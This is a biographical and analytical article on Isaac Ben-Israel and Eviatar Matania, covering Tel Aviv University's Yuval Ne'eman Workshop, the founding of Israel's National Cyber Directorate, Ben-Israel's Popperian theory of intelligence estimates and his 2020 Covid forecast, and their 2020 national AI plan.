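# Isaac Ben-Israel, Eviatar Matania and Tel Aviv University's Yuval Ne'eman Workshop

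## Isaac Ben-Israel, Eviatar Matania, the workshop and Israel's cyber agency

Isaac Ben-Israel, born in 1949, is a retired Israeli major general and philosopher of science. Eviatar Matania, born in 1966, trained as a mathematician and ran Israel's national cyber agency for its first six years. Both teach at Tel Aviv University, and both did their best-known work for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Ben-Israel led the task force that proposed the cyber agency, and Matania built the agency. In 2020 they sent Netanyahu a national plan for artificial intelligence. Ben-Israel also founded the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security, a research and conference body at the university. Some of its members helped run his first cyber task force.

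### From the air force to the Space Agency

Ben-Israel joined the air force straight from school in 1967 and served until 2002. According to his Tel Aviv University staff profile, *Prof. Isaac Ben-Israel*, he worked in operations, intelligence and weapons development, and in 1972 he won the Israel Defence Award for a weapon-delivery system for the F-4E fighter. He then headed the air force's Operations Research Branch, which applies mathematics to mission planning, and in that job he helped plan the 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Later he headed the analysis and assessment division of air force intelligence. He finished a doctorate at Tel Aviv University in 1988, and his first books are about how intelligence analysts reason.

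From 1991 to 1997 Ben-Israel ran military research and development for the army and the Ministry of Defence. In January 1998 he became a major general and head of the Defence R&D Directorate (MAFAT), which directs weapons research for both. There he started work on missile-carrying drones for destroying rocket launchers and on a constellation of reconnaissance satellites. He retired in 2002.

Ben-Israel ran for the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in 2006 as 31st on the list of Kadima, a centrist party. Kadima won 29 seats, so he entered only in June 2007, when Shimon Peres gave up his seat to become president. He sat on the foreign affairs and security, finance, and science committees and chaired a subcommittee on homeland security. He had left the Knesset by February 2009.

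Ben-Israel chaired the Israel Space Agency for much longer, from 2005 to 2022. His university profile and a speaker biography from Cyber Week, the university's annual cyber conference, are out of date and still list him as chair. Dan Blumberg of Ben-Gurion University took over in 2022. Shimrit Maman, who runs a remote sensing laboratory there, has since succeeded Blumberg, according to Ynet's *Israel appoints Dr. Shimrit Maman as first female head of space agency*. JNS's *Meet the Israeli woman breaking barriers in space* dates her appointment ceremony to 22 July 2025, and The Jerusalem Post gives her term as three years.

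Alongside his public posts, Ben-Israel has a business, RAY-TOP (Technology Opportunities) Ltd, which he founded in 2002 and which advises governments and companies on technology and strategy. Lahav, the university's executive-education school, also lists him as founder and chief executive of RAY TOP Singapore and as a partner in a firm named Cyber Security Group. His ties to Singapore go back to 2002, when its government gave him a defence technology award. He joined its Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council in 2012 and the board of A*STAR, its public research agency, a year later. He was therefore selling advice on technology and strategy during years in which he also chaired Israel's Space Agency and its National Council for Research and Development and led task forces for the prime minister. Tel Aviv University lists both the company and the public posts but does not explain how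 he kept them separate. The overlap is relevant to readers of his policy advice, though it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

### What the workshop does

Ben-Israel launched the workshop in 2002 with the university's Hartog School of government and its Security Studies Program. He named it for Yuval Ne'eman, the physicist and politician who founded the Israel Space Agency in 1983. The workshop's *About* page describes its work as research and policy papers on national security and a long series of conferences, and gives the purpose of both as "an open and fruitful dialogue with the general public".

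The guest lists are less open than that suggests, or at least more senior. At the opening conference, on 26 November 2002, Ben-Israel lectured on computer warfare, Moshe Ya'alon, then chief of the general staff, spoke on technology in the building of the army, and Peres spoke on science in security policy since Ben-Gurion. Meetings on missiles, nuclear energy, law, military ethics and the life sciences followed within two years. The mix of people has hardly changed since. In April 2024, six months after Israeli intelligence failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the workshop held a day-long meeting on the methodology of intelligence assessment. The programme in the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *Past Conferences* archive lists six former heads of military intelligence and a former head of the Mossad. Ben-Israel opened with a talk on the logic of assessment.

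The latest copy of the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *Past Conferences* page, generated in August 2026, lists 119 conferences and 703 speakers. An older copy lists 69 conferences and 658 speakers. The newer conference count is the one to use, but with some caution. It includes a breakfast for chief information officers, a reunion of air force veterans and an event that was still three weeks away when the workshop compiled the list, and it omits most of Cyber Week, which has a separate archive.

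Cyber Week is by far the largest of these events. Ben-Israel told The Jerusalem Post that it started as a one-day conference and grew because the organisers kept finding that they also had to discuss law, ransomware, psychology and business. In 2024 it ran together with a sister event, AI Week, lasted four days and drew 7,000 people, 12 per cent of them from abroad, according to Canadian Friends of Tel Aviv University's *Cyber Week 2024* (2024). The hosts that year included the workshop, the Foreign Ministry and the National Cyber Directorate, the agency that grew out of Ben-Israel's recommendations.

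The workshop also runs war games through its simulation laboratory, SIMLAB. The workshop's *SIMLAB* page describes a November 2013 game in which former heads of Israel's security and intelligence bodies played the prime minister and the army's commanders in a conflict with a cyber component, so that the organisers could watch how they made decisions. A game in June 2015 dealt with the nuclear agreement that world powers were then negotiating with Iran. The players concluded that a sophisticated cyber attack without a clear trail could wreck the agreement by increasing distrust between Iran and the United States, as The Jerusalem Post's *Cyber attack 'could derail Iranian nuclear agreement,' war game finds* reported. In March 2022, a month into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Ben-Israel and SIMLAB's head, Haim Assa, wrote the scenario for a game on that war, according to the Blavatnik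 Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center's *Russia-Ukraine Simulation*. The results of such games are the judgements of experienced people responding to a scenario somebody else wrote, so they can reveal a danger that nobody had planned for but are poor evidence of how likely it is.

Ben-Israel still leads the workshop. He is "Chairman" in his Cyber Week biography and "Head" in the 2026 conference programme. Gili Drob-Heistein, listed as executive director on the workshop's *Our Team* page, manages it day to day. Since 2014 she has also managed the Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center, a larger university centre which Ben-Israel heads too. The two bodies share so many researchers and events that they are hard to tell apart from outside.

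The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's research staff is small and works mostly on cyber policy. The workshop's *Researchers* page lists, among others, Daniel Cohen, who studies influence operations; Omree Wechsler, who works on national cyber strategies and election security; and Ofir Barel, head of the cyber and AI team. Liran Antebi, a specialist in drones and military autonomy, is a senior visiting researcher. The workshop's *Fellows* are Roey Tzezana, who writes on emerging technologies; Deborah Housen-Couriel, a lawyer who co-chaired the regulation committee of Ben-Israel's first cyber task force; and Ilan Scialom, a geopolitical analyst whose subjects include the considerable rivalry between Israeli agencies over cyber defence.

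Opponents of the workshop object that it ties a university to weapons development. In support, the British Committee for the Universities of Palestine, which campaigns for an academic boycott of Israel, has circulated an English translation of Tel Aviv University's own announcement, *Yuval Neeman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security for Youth* (2010). The announcement describes a seminar on "Science and Technology in the Service of Security" for more than 500 gifted high-school pupils. The workshop organised it with Talpiot, an elite military science programme, and the Defence R&D Directorate. The speakers came from the directorate and from the arms makers Elta, Rafael and Elbit. Ben-Israel said the aim was to show pupils what the army and industry were doing and to encourage deeper study. Jacob Nagel, then a deputy head of the directorate and later chairman of a government committee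 on AI, spoke of educating young people in love of science and "love of the state".

The announcement is good evidence of a close tie, and of an effort to recruit, or at least to interest, future weapons engineers while they were still at school. It is not evidence that anyone at the workshop designs weapons, and the workshop's published output consists of papers, conferences and games. The workshop stresses public dialogue on its *About* page, but on its *National Initiatives* page it describes itself as a "catalyst for cutting-edge research and development" that enhances the country's technological capabilities. The chairman of Rafael and the chief executive of Israel Aerospace Industries were on the programme of its August 2025 conference on the war with Iran. Critics who think a university should keep its distance from arms makers will find their objection confirmed by the workshop's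 own archive, while people who think defence policy improves when generals and engineers have to explain themselves in a lecture hall will see the same programmes as the workshop's purpose.

### The first task forces

The workshop's website lists space, cyber security and AI as national programmes "initiated and led by the Workshop". The space programme came first. In 2009, President Peres and Netanyahu initiated a task force, led by Ben-Israel and Science Ministry director Menachem Greenbloom, to examine the national space programme and strengthen Israel's space industry. The government received the task force's recommendations in June 2010, and a new programme began in 2012. Ben-Israel had already chaired the Space Agency for several years, so the review partly covered his own work.

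For cyber security, "initiated" overstates the workshop's part. In its own history, the National Cyber Bureau traces the initiative to an instruction from Netanyahu in November 2010 and says Ben-Israel led it as chairman of the National Council for Research and Development. The history does not mention the workshop. The workshop contributed people, namely Housen-Couriel and the researcher Ram Levi, who coordinated the whole task force as its secretary.

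The Bureau and the workshop date the task force to 2010, while Ben-Israel's university profile says Netanyahu appointed him in 2011. The later date probably arose because the public first heard of the task force in May 2011, when Netanyahu presented it at a press conference. Globes' *Gov't sets up national cybernetic taskforce* reported it that day as a new body, and International Business Times' *Eye on tech exports, Israel launches cyber command* described the 80-person team as a "cyber command". When Ben-Israel brought his recommendations to a Knesset committee later in 2011, Globes' *Israel vulnerable to cyber attack on civilian targets* reported that he had been appointed only "two months ago". Eighty people could not have produced a national plan in two months, and the Bureau, which gives the earlier date, inherited the task force's work. The task force began in November 2010 and had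 largely finished by the time the newspapers announced it.

Its subject was a gap in the existing rules. Under Resolution 84/B of December 2002, a unit of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, guided the operators of critical infrastructure in protecting their computers. This arrangement did not cover hospitals, clinics, local councils or gas plants. Ram Levi, in *The Fifth Fighting Space*, called such systems "sub-critical" because the country could do without any one of them but would be seriously harmed if they failed together. There was also no single office that set policy for civilian networks.

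The task force gave Netanyahu twelve recommendations, including a national headquarters for cyber policy, a research centre for high-performance computing, more research grants and school programmes, and regulation to help the cyber industry grow. Its stated aim was to place Israel among the world's top five countries in the field. The recommendation on Levi's list that proved contentious was to enlarge the Shin Bet's information security authority into an operational body that would also cover the civilian sector.

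The government agreed to create the headquarters and postponed the rest of that question. Resolution 3611 of 7 August 2011, published in English as the Government of Israel's *Advancing National Cyberspace Capabilities* (2011), created the National Cyber Bureau in the Prime Minister's Office. Its head would report directly to the prime minister, serve a three-year term that could be extended by three years, and submit a work plan within 90 days, based on principles that Ben-Israel had outlined. The resolution mentions him by name, which is rare for an outside adviser and is the clearest evidence of how much of the design was his.

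The Bureau, however, was an advisory body with modest powers and a budget of at most NIS 4.5 million (new Israeli shekels) for 2011. The resolution did not apply to the army, the police, the Shin Bet, the Mossad or the defence establishment, which were to agree separate arrangements with the Bureau. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, also singles out this exclusion as important. Where no agency was responsible for a problem, or several were interfering with one another's work, the Bureau could decide who should handle it. But the head of any agency affected could object in writing, and the disputed part of the decision then had no force until the prime minister or the cabinet ruled on it, so the Bureau would depend on Netanyahu's support in any dispute with a powerful agency.

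### Matania and the making of the Directorate

Matania took on this job on 1 January 2012. He had come up through the same defence research world as Ben-Israel, a generation later. In 1984 he entered Talpiot, a programme whose cadets take a science degree before going into military research. He studied physics and mathematics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, then took a master's degree in mathematics at Tel Aviv, specialising in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. His thesis, listed in his Tel Aviv University staff profile, *פרופ' אביתר מתניה*, was on how the timing of detection changes each side's best strategy in safeguards problems, in which an inspector tries to catch an operator who may be diverting material. He spent some years in venture capital and from 2002 managed scientific manpower programmes, including Talpiot, at the Defence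 R&D Directorate. In 2008 he received a doctorate in the psychology of judgement and decision-making, with a dissertation on how people perceive discrimination and injustice.

Each man's university profile presents him as a founder of the cyber agency. According to the documents, Ben-Israel's task force proposed the Bureau and drew up its principles, and Matania hired the staff, wrote the work plans and ran it.

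In its first years the Bureau mostly funded programmes and built connections. It opened a situation room to gather a national picture of cyber threats and share it among defence bodies, government and companies. With the Chief Scientist of the industry ministry it set up Kidma, a NIS 80 million programme for the cyber defence industry over two years from 2013. Masad, a smaller programme with the Defence R&D Directorate, had NIS 10 million for technologies with both civilian and military uses. For 2012 to 2014, NIS 32 million went into an academic research fund and NIS 16 million into scholarships. The Bureau also supported a three-year computing course for outstanding teenagers from Israel's outlying areas. Academic research had been a priority for Ben-Israel, and Resolution 3611 had asked for a study of a university cyber centre. Several universities opened such centres during Matania's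 tenure, including Tel Aviv's Blavatnik center, which Ben-Israel has headed since 2014.

That left open who would defend a hospital or a bank under attack. The Bureau and the Shin Bet both wanted the job, and Netanyahu let them compete for it for most of a year. Barak Ravid (2014), in *Israeli security agencies in turf battle over cyber war; Netanyahu to decide*, reported in September that five separate opinion papers had reached the prime minister. According to Tel Aviv University, Netanyahu appointed Ben-Israel in 2014 to lead a second task force, whose work resulted in the cabinet decision of February 2015. This claim comes from Ben-Israel's own profile, which doesn't name the task force's members or describe its advice, so it deserves less weight than the well-documented account of the first task force. The Jerusalem Post at the time attributed the outcome to "staff work".

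Netanyahu settled the matter against the Shin Bet in September 2014. The Government of Israel's *New National Authority for Operative Cyber Defense* (2014) announced that he would create a separate authority for operational cyber defence of the civilian sphere and had told Matania to set it up. The 2011 task force had got its operational body, but as a new civilian agency, whereas Levi had described an enlargement of the existing one.

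The cabinet gave this legal form on 15 February 2015 in Resolution 2444, the Government of Israel's *Advancing the National Preparedness for Cyber Security* (2015). The new National Cyber Security Authority would handle attacks as they happened, run a national emergency response team for companies and the public sector, and raise standards of protection across the economy. The Bureau remained responsible for policy, strategy and building national capacity. Together the two formed the National Cyber Directorate. As head of the Bureau, Matania also became head of the Directorate and approved the Authority's work plans, but the Authority's own chief was fully responsible for operations. The cabinet also ordered an outline for moving the protection of essential computer systems from the Shin Bet to the Authority within three years, while stating that neither new body had authority over matters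 that the law assigned to the Shin Bet.

Al-Monitor (2015) reported that lawyers and cyber experts had a different concern from the Shin Bet's. They complained that the proposal contained no civil mechanism for inspecting and controlling the new authority, beginning with periodic reports to the government and the public. The published text largely supports their complaint. It does provide a real safeguard by requiring the Attorney General to approve rules on what information the early-warning system may collect and how the state may use it. The only other overseer it creates is an advisory committee of at most five people, all of whom the prime minister appoints. The addendum on budgets and cooperation with the defence agencies is secret. The cabinet asked for a draft cyber law within six months, but a bill was not published until 2018.

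Near the end of Matania's term, Netanyahu merged the Bureau and the Authority, two units under one head, into a single Directorate responsible for both policy and operations. Israel Defense's *Israel to Unify National Cyber Units* described the merger as the end of a process that had begun with the Bureau in 2012.

Matania left at the end of 2017 and became a professor at Tel Aviv University in 2018. He heads its master's programmes in security studies and in cyber politics and government, as well as the Elrom centre for air and space studies. Until 2021 he also taught at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Like Ben-Israel, he has a consulting practice, and its clients include technology companies, venture capital funds and senior officials.

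Matania's connection with the workshop is looser than the frequent pairing of the two names suggests. He was a research associate there while working on his doctorate and has spoken at its events, including in April 2018 on whether states could form a "cyber club" like the nuclear one. Tel Aviv University lists no post for him at the workshop. His main link to it is the AI plan, which he and Ben-Israel co-chaired from 2018 to 2020 and published with the workshop.

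## Their writing on intelligence, cyber defence, technology and forecasting

Ben-Israel writes mainly about how an intelligence analyst can get from scattered reports to a sound conclusion about an enemy, a subject he came to from the philosophy of science. The publications listed in Tel Aviv University's *Ben-Israel Isaac, Cohn Institute* include two essays in the army journal Ma'arachot, "The Logic of Learning Military Lessons" (1986) and "Where Did Clausewitz Go Wrong?" (1988). In 1989 he published a Hebrew book, *Dialogues on Science and Military Intelligence*, and a long English article, *Philosophy and Methodology of Intelligence*, subtitled "The Logic of Estimate Process". PhilArchive, an online index of philosophy, also lists his 1999 Hebrew book on the philosophy of intelligence. Matania writes more about questions of strategy and organisation, such as who should defend what and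 how a small country keeps a technological lead.

### Refutation and the intelligence estimate

An intelligence estimate is a judgement about what an adversary can do or means to do. Ben-Israel's theory of how to make one rests on the work of the philosopher Karl Popper, who started from the old problem that repeated observations do not prove a general rule. Europeans assumed that all swans were white until they saw black ones in Australia in the seventeenth century. *Intelligence and Criticism*, another article in Ma'arachot, uses the same example. It describes an estimate as an argument that rests on assumptions, so anyone who wants a better estimate has to criticise them.

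Popper's solution relied on an asymmetry between confirming and refuting a hypothesis. If a hypothesis implies that an observer will see a certain thing, seeing it does not establish the hypothesis, because a rival hypothesis may imply the same thing. But if the observer looks properly and does not see it, the hypothesis is false. Popper concluded that scientists should propose theories that rule something out and then look for what the theories rule out. A theory that survives this search is better tested but remains a conjecture.

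Ben-Israel applied this to intelligence estimates. The analyst starts with several rival hypotheses about the enemy, works out what each one rules out, and directs the collection of information there. Reports that fit every hypothesis don't help the analyst choose between them, however many arrive. The hypothesis that nobody has managed to refute becomes the estimate until somebody refutes it. This goes against the habit of collecting reports that support a view and growing more confident as they accumulate. Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer, makes a similar argument about weapons and doctrine in *The Force-Building Process as a Scientific Theory*. He writes that once an army has adopted a doctrine, nobody inside the army tries to refute it, and the enemy may do so at the worst time, during a war.

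The theory leaves open where hypotheses come from. Ben-Israel discussed this in letters with Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who denied that science has any single method. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they discussed whether anyone can make an estimate without a conceptual framework, how to build such a framework, and what risks it carries. A follower of Popper has to say that no one can, because an analyst with no prior idea of what the enemy might be doing cannot tell which reports matter. Feyerabend went much further, writing in a letter quoted in *Feyerabend and Minimalist Ontology* (2012) that reality "has no well-defined structure" and responds differently depending on how people investigate it. This view is less strange when applied to an enemy general than to planets, because the general knows that someone is watching him.

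### October 1973: exercise or attack

Ben-Israel thought that Popper's kind of reasoning might have helped Israel in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Yom Kippur. Military intelligence was working from an assumption that Israelis later called "the conception". Small Wars Journal (2026) describes it as the belief that no rational Arab leader would start a war, because any attack on Israel would almost certainly fail and Arab leaders could see that. Its more specific form was that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Good sources supported the conception, and it had apparently proved right several times. But during 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided on a limited war instead, which he could fight with the weapons he already had. He planned to take some of Sinai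 under the cover of his air defences and force negotiations.

In the first days of October, Egyptian forces were massing along the Suez Canal, apparently for an exercise. The buildup fitted an attack equally well, so an analyst who expected either one could take each new unit as confirmation. By Ben-Israel's standard, these reports could not help anyone choose between the two explanations. RIEAS, a research institute in Athens, suggests it is more useful to ask whether Israel had seen such a buildup before.

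Some signs did not fit the exercise well. Reports that Egyptian soldiers had permission to break the Ramadan fast were odd for routine training, though not impossible. Rami Luntz, the head of Israeli naval intelligence, saw changes in the Egyptian navy that he took for war preparations. The report hardest to explain as part of an exercise came on the night of 4 October, when Israel learned from an intercept that the Soviet Union was evacuating its advisers' families from Syria. No exercise requires that, so something unusual was happening, but the evacuation did not prove that an attack was coming. Moscow might have feared an Israeli strike on Syria, and Israeli analysts already explained the Syrian build-up as fear of such a strike.

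Eli Ze'ira, the head of military intelligence, later testified that the evacuation troubled him because he could not explain it, but he kept the conception. He told the Agranat Commission, the state inquiry into the war, that he would hold to the conception until new facts undermined it, which sounds surprisingly like Popper. He relied on secret listening devices inside Egypt for those facts. The devices ran for only a few hours in the days before the war and picked up nothing special, which reassured Israel's leaders. Historians and former officers say Ze'ira had refused to switch them on earlier because he thought war unlikely and did not want to risk exposing them. He denies this. Ze'ira was waiting for facts that would refute the conception, but Ben-Israel's method requires the analyst to look for them.

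### Deception, bad reports and missing hypotheses

An enemy can exploit this method too. Egypt and Syria deceived Israel even though Israeli intelligence had enough indicators to give warning, according to Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017). Egypt had held exercises for years, so one more looked normal. A deceiver can hide facts that contradict the hypothesis he wants his enemy to believe, or plant a false fact that seems to refute the true hypothesis. The best defence is to treat deception as another hypothesis with its own consequences, and to give most weight to signs that the deceiver does not control or could not easily fake, such as a Soviet evacuation, rather than signs he can stage, such as an exercise.

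Unreliable reports are harder to deal with. A black swan refutes the rule only if it really is a swan and is black. When a report contradicts a hypothesis, the analyst can give up either one, and he cannot decide which by logic alone. Ashraf Marwan, the Mossad's best source in Egypt, warned of war the night before it began, and the heads of military intelligence were still not certain. An analyst cannot repeat events the way a scientist repeats an experiment, but he can check the report against independent sources.

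Refutation also doesn't rank the hypotheses that survive it. A prime minister deciding whether to call up the reserves, at great cost, needs some idea of how likely war is. Popper rejected the inductive reasoning people usually use to estimate such probabilities, and critics think he went too far. Refutation is still useful for eliminating bad hypotheses, but it is well short of a complete method, because the analyst has to judge the rest by ordinary likelihood.

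Analysts also cannot test a hypothesis that nobody has thought of, and in 1973 military intelligence did not seriously consider that Sadat might launch a limited war. In *On Surprise, Framing and Intelligence Research*, Yoni Hertz blames both that surprise and the Hamas attack of October 2023 partly on an interpretive style of research that keeps analysts from seeing alternatives. He wants every study to cover the full range of the enemy's options and to test its expectations against events, which would at least give analysts more hypotheses to try to refute.

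The failures of 1973 and 2023 suggest that method was only part of the problem. On 5 October 1973, five of the six senior analysts responsible for Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who relied on their department did not know this. Better logic would not have helped those five, who had already reached the right answer. Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 failure, argues in *Between Two Failures* that 2023 was to a large extent a failure of collection as well as of judgement. Analysts need contrary evidence to refute a mistaken view, and Israel had neglected critical kinds of collection while holding to the view that Hamas was deterred.

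### The 70-day forecast

On 13 April 2020, Ben-Israel told Israel's Channel 12 that new Covid-19 cases peaked after about 40 days and fell almost to zero after 70, wherever the virus struck and whatever governments did. He called the closures "mass hysteria", according to The Times of Israel's *Top Israeli prof claims simple stats show virus plays itself out* (2020).

In *The end of exponential growth*, a paper released that week, Ben-Israel (2020) used official counts of confirmed cases to trace the Israeli total from one on 20 February to 12,758 on 16 April, and compared it with curves from other countries. Zvi Ziegler of the Technion, Israel's institute of technology, gave him weekly averages for Israel and twenty other countries. The main measure was each day's new cases as a percentage of all cases so far. This was typically around 30 per cent early on, fell below 10 per cent after six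 weeks and below 5 per cent a week later. The curves for Italy and Sweden looked alike to him, although Italy had locked down and Sweden had not. He therefore advised the government to bring half the workforce back by 19 April and everyone else within another week or two, except in areas of high infection, while keeping masks, wider testing and a ban on mass gatherings.

He said, "I have no explanation," and guessed that the cause might be climate or a natural life span for the virus. Gabi Barbash, a hospital director and former head of the Health Ministry, told viewers that the death tolls would have been far higher without the closures and that people would be living with the virus for the next year. He urged the country not to let mathematicians who knew nothing about biology decide when to lift the lockdown.

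The paper's weakness is partly mathematical. Ben-Israel used new daily cases as a percentage of total cases to date, which falls even when the epidemic does not. If there were 700 new cases every day, each day's cases would be 5 per cent of the total on day 20 and 1.4 per cent on day 70.

According to Last's *The First Wave of COVID-19 in Israel*, the country's daily counts fell from a peak of 1,131 to slightly more than 100 on 30 April. That was 70 days after Ben-Israel's starting date, and in May he said that he had been right. But anyone who believed in lockdowns would also have predicted a fall after what Last calls extreme lockdown measures, so the fall, like the troops at the canal, fitted both hypotheses. Telling them apart required evidence from countries with light restrictions and from what happened once restrictions ended. Singapore, which Ben-Israel cited as a country that had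 not shut its economy, had closed most workplaces on 7 April, six days before he spoke, and its cases were still climbing. Israel reopened in May. Infections rose again over the summer, and the government imposed a second lockdown in September, when daily cases were several times the spring peak, and a third in December.

The forecast failed by the standard Ben-Israel himself had taught, but that does not mean he was wrong about everything. He accepted in his own paper that a full lockdown reduces the spread. It was also reasonable to ask how much closing workplaces helped beyond masks, testing and distancing, and whether the gain justified a cost he put at 100 billion shekels a month. Neither question depended on the number 70.

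### Matania's three layers

Matania explained his best-known idea, which concerns the division of labour in cyber defence, in a 2016 interview with Barbara Opall-Rome, *Eviatar Matania, Head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate*. He started from the organisations that own the computers, which he regarded as the country's digital frontier. He said most planners start by asking who the enemy is and what technology is coming, but he had found that these questions did not lead to a strategy. The official strategy, as Digital Watch's *Israel national cybersecurity strategy* reproduces it, has three layers: aggregate cyber robustness, systemic cyber resilience and national cyber defence.

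Robustness is what an organisation does whether or not anyone attacks it. Resilience is its capacity to contain an attack and recover. National defence is the state's response to a campaign too large or skilled for the victims to handle. According to The CyberWire's *Elements of a National Cyber Security Strategy*, the government has a different role in each layer: it can regulate robustness, it supports resilience because companies cannot manage alone, and it takes charge of defence.

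Suppose that criminals email a hospital's staff a document that locks the files of anyone who opens it. Robustness consists of the filter that stops most of the emails, the updated software, the training, and the copies of patient records on a separate system. The state gives guidance, but the hospital has to do the work. One nurse opens the document anyway, and two wards lose their records. Resilience is the response to such a breach. The hospital calls the national emergency response team, whose analysts identify the program, help to isolate the infected machines and restore the records, and send other hospitals the details they need to block it. By morning the same program has appeared in six hospitals and an ambulance service. The National Cyber Security Authority then runs a national operation to stop the campaign, while the police, the intelligence services or the army deal with the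 people behind it.

Matania put the boundary of his agency's work at this last point. The agency dealt with attacks and left attackers to the army and the intelligence services. This clear rule suited a new civilian agency that had to work alongside the Shin Bet. It is less clear during an incident, because defenders can often block a campaign faster if they know who is running it and from which servers. Matania therefore had liaison officers with the army and the intelligence organisations. He also said that the first two layers, properly built, would mitigate 95 per cent of threats, but gave no source for the figure. The remaining 5 per cent would include the most capable attackers, so the figure is a poor guide to how much damage attacks would still do.

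### Technology in Israeli strategy

Matania turned from cyber defence to technology as a whole in *The Elusive Presence of Technology in Israel's Strategic Security Thinking* (Matania, Podhorzer and Daniel, 2022), written with two student researchers. The three asked how well Israel's planners understand the technological edge they rely on. They argued that budgets and research rankings mostly measure the results of decisions taken long ago, so they read strategy documents instead and checked each one for "ends, ways and means": what the state wants, how it will get it, and with what resources.

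They compared three Israeli texts with one another: a later reassessment of the Meridor Committee's 2006 national security doctrine, the army's published strategy of 2018, and the 2017 cyber security strategy. They then compared the three with the American national security strategy of 2017 and the British one of 2015.

All three Israeli documents treat technology as essential, but two of them hardly explain how to maintain it. Two of the Meridor Committee's nine principles concern Israel's qualitative edge, and the committee recommended work on drones, precision weapons, space and defence against rockets. It said little about how to train people or how much to invest, though it discussed terrorism in detail. The army's strategy gives technical staff the same priority as combat soldiers. It does not discuss when to develop a weapon at home and when to buy one, or the cooperation with the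 United States that supplies aircraft such as the F-35. Only the cyber strategy explains how to reach the goal, through its own research unit, a role for universities and programmes for schoolchildren, but it omits budgets. The American and British strategies discuss education, recruitment, research and allies at length, and treat technological leadership as a goal in itself.

Matania and colleagues suspect that Israeli planners assume a strong civilian industry will maintain Israel's edge as a by-product. They also note that few people around the general staff table understand technology. Leaders such as David Ben-Gurion, Yitzhak Rabin and Netanyahu did push particular projects, but Matania and colleagues see these as single decisions rather than a strategy.

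Matania led the writing of the cyber strategy, the only Israeli document the paper rates highly. The three men disclose this in a note and cite another scholar, Dmitry Adamsky, to support the high mark. The comparison is also uneven, as they partly concede. National leaders had approved the American and British texts, which covered the economy as well as defence, while no Israeli government had adopted any of the three Israeli documents. Some of the gap therefore comes from comparing different kinds of document. Since Israel built its lead without a written strategy, the paper can show that the documents are thin, but not yet that this has done harm.

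The paper also quotes a different worry from the American strategy, that the United States had wrongly believed technology could make up for smaller forces. After the Hamas attack, the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) criticised Israel on similar grounds, saying that trust in technological sophistication had helped leave Netanyahu blindsided. Matania and colleagues ask how to preserve the technological edge, but say much less about what commanders stop doing once they have it.

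*AI is Everywhere Since October 7*, a Yuval Ne'eman Workshop notice dated 25 February 2025, states that the war accelerated the use of AI in defence, cyber security and mass communication. The notice names no author, so it is not evidence of what Ben-Israel or Matania thinks.

### The laser argument

Ben-Israel had meanwhile argued for years over Nautilus, a joint American and Israeli project to destroy short-range rockets in flight with a chemical laser. Its test version shot down Katyusha rockets in New Mexico in 2000, while he headed the Defence R&D Directorate. The United States later withdrew its funding, and Israel did not carry on alone. During the fighting in Gaza and Lebanon in 2006, Ben-Israel called for Israel to revive the mobile version and make it a central part of its air defences. Lasers are attractive because each shot costs far less than an interceptor missile.

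Defence officials replied that the laser was bulky and expensive, needed hazardous chemicals and worked badly through cloud. They chose Iron Dome, which fires interceptor missiles and shot down its first rocket in 2011. Rafael later developed Iron Beam, a laser that runs on electricity, and the army received its first operational system in December 2025.

Iron Beam supports Ben-Israel's general claim that lasers would have a place in rocket defence. It offers weaker support for the particular laser he wanted in 2006, because it uses a different kind of laser and works alongside Iron Dome, whose missiles still work when cloud blocks the beam. His case was strongest for the years before 2011, when the towns near Gaza had no interceptors and even a clumsy laser might have stopped some rockets.

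## What their 2020 AI plan proposed and why

In 2018 Netanyahu asked Ben-Israel and Matania to do for artificial intelligence what they had done for cyber security. As in 2010, the goal was for Israel to rank among the world's top five countries, this time within five years. They called the project the National Initiative for Secured Intelligent Systems, with "intelligent systems" meaning AI and related technologies such as robotics, sensors and advanced computing. Ben-Israel wanted the word "secured" because a country that relies more on computers has more to lose from an attack on them.

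Some 300 volunteers from government, the army, universities and industry prepared the groundwork in expert teams, each comparing Israel with other countries on one subject, such as ethics or cyber security. The plan lists 14 teams, but other accounts give 15, including Globes' *Israel's national AI plan unveiled*, which described a draft in November 2019. The chairs hoped to submit the plan in January 2020, when Israel was between its second and third elections in a year. The finished report, *The National Initiative For Secured Intelligent Systems* (Ben-Israel and Matania, 2020), reached the Prime Minister's Office that September. *Harnessing Innovation* (Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman, 2020), a version for foreign readers, followed a month later as a report for CAHAI, the Council of Europe's committee on AI. Leehe Friedman had coordinated the initiative, and the three wrote in a personal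 capacity.

The target was more ambitious by some measures than by others. Israel already ranked third in the world for AI startups, behind the United States and China, in a 2018 count by the consultancy Roland Berger and the investment firm Asgard. In AI publications per head, it ranked only 18th in 2017. Israel could have stayed third in startups without a plan, but rising in the publications ranking required years of training researchers.

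### What the plan would build

The plan has three axes: infrastructure, enabling conditions and national capacity. Much of it covers things that many organisations need but no single company has much reason to provide. The draft Globes saw proposed a tender for a shared AI cloud inside Israel, four to six university research centres, more foreign research students and a school-leaving exam in AI. It would also have let senior academics spend much more time in industry, because neither universities nor Israeli companies could match the salaries the technology giants were offering. That might keep some researchers in the country, but it would also leave them less time to train students, which was another of the plan's aims.

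The finished plan adds four national projects. In health, a national system would manage patients remotely, speed up emergency treatment and compare hospitals' results. In transport, one whole metropolitan area would get smart traffic lights. Farmers would get early detection of pests and crop diseases. The security project would collect and analyse civilian data in normal times and help leaders make decisions in an epidemic, natural disaster or war.

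Ben-Israel and colleagues justify these choices by population growth and crowding. They note that Israel's population grows by 1.9 per cent a year, against 0.54 per cent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that over 40 per cent of Israelis live on less than 7 per cent of the land. They argue that this overloads hospitals and roads, and that AI might let the state serve more people at lower cost. The government would also become a large customer for Israeli companies, which would improve their products and so increase demand. In the plan, "ecosystem" means the resulting exchange of people, money and knowledge between universities, industry, government and the military.

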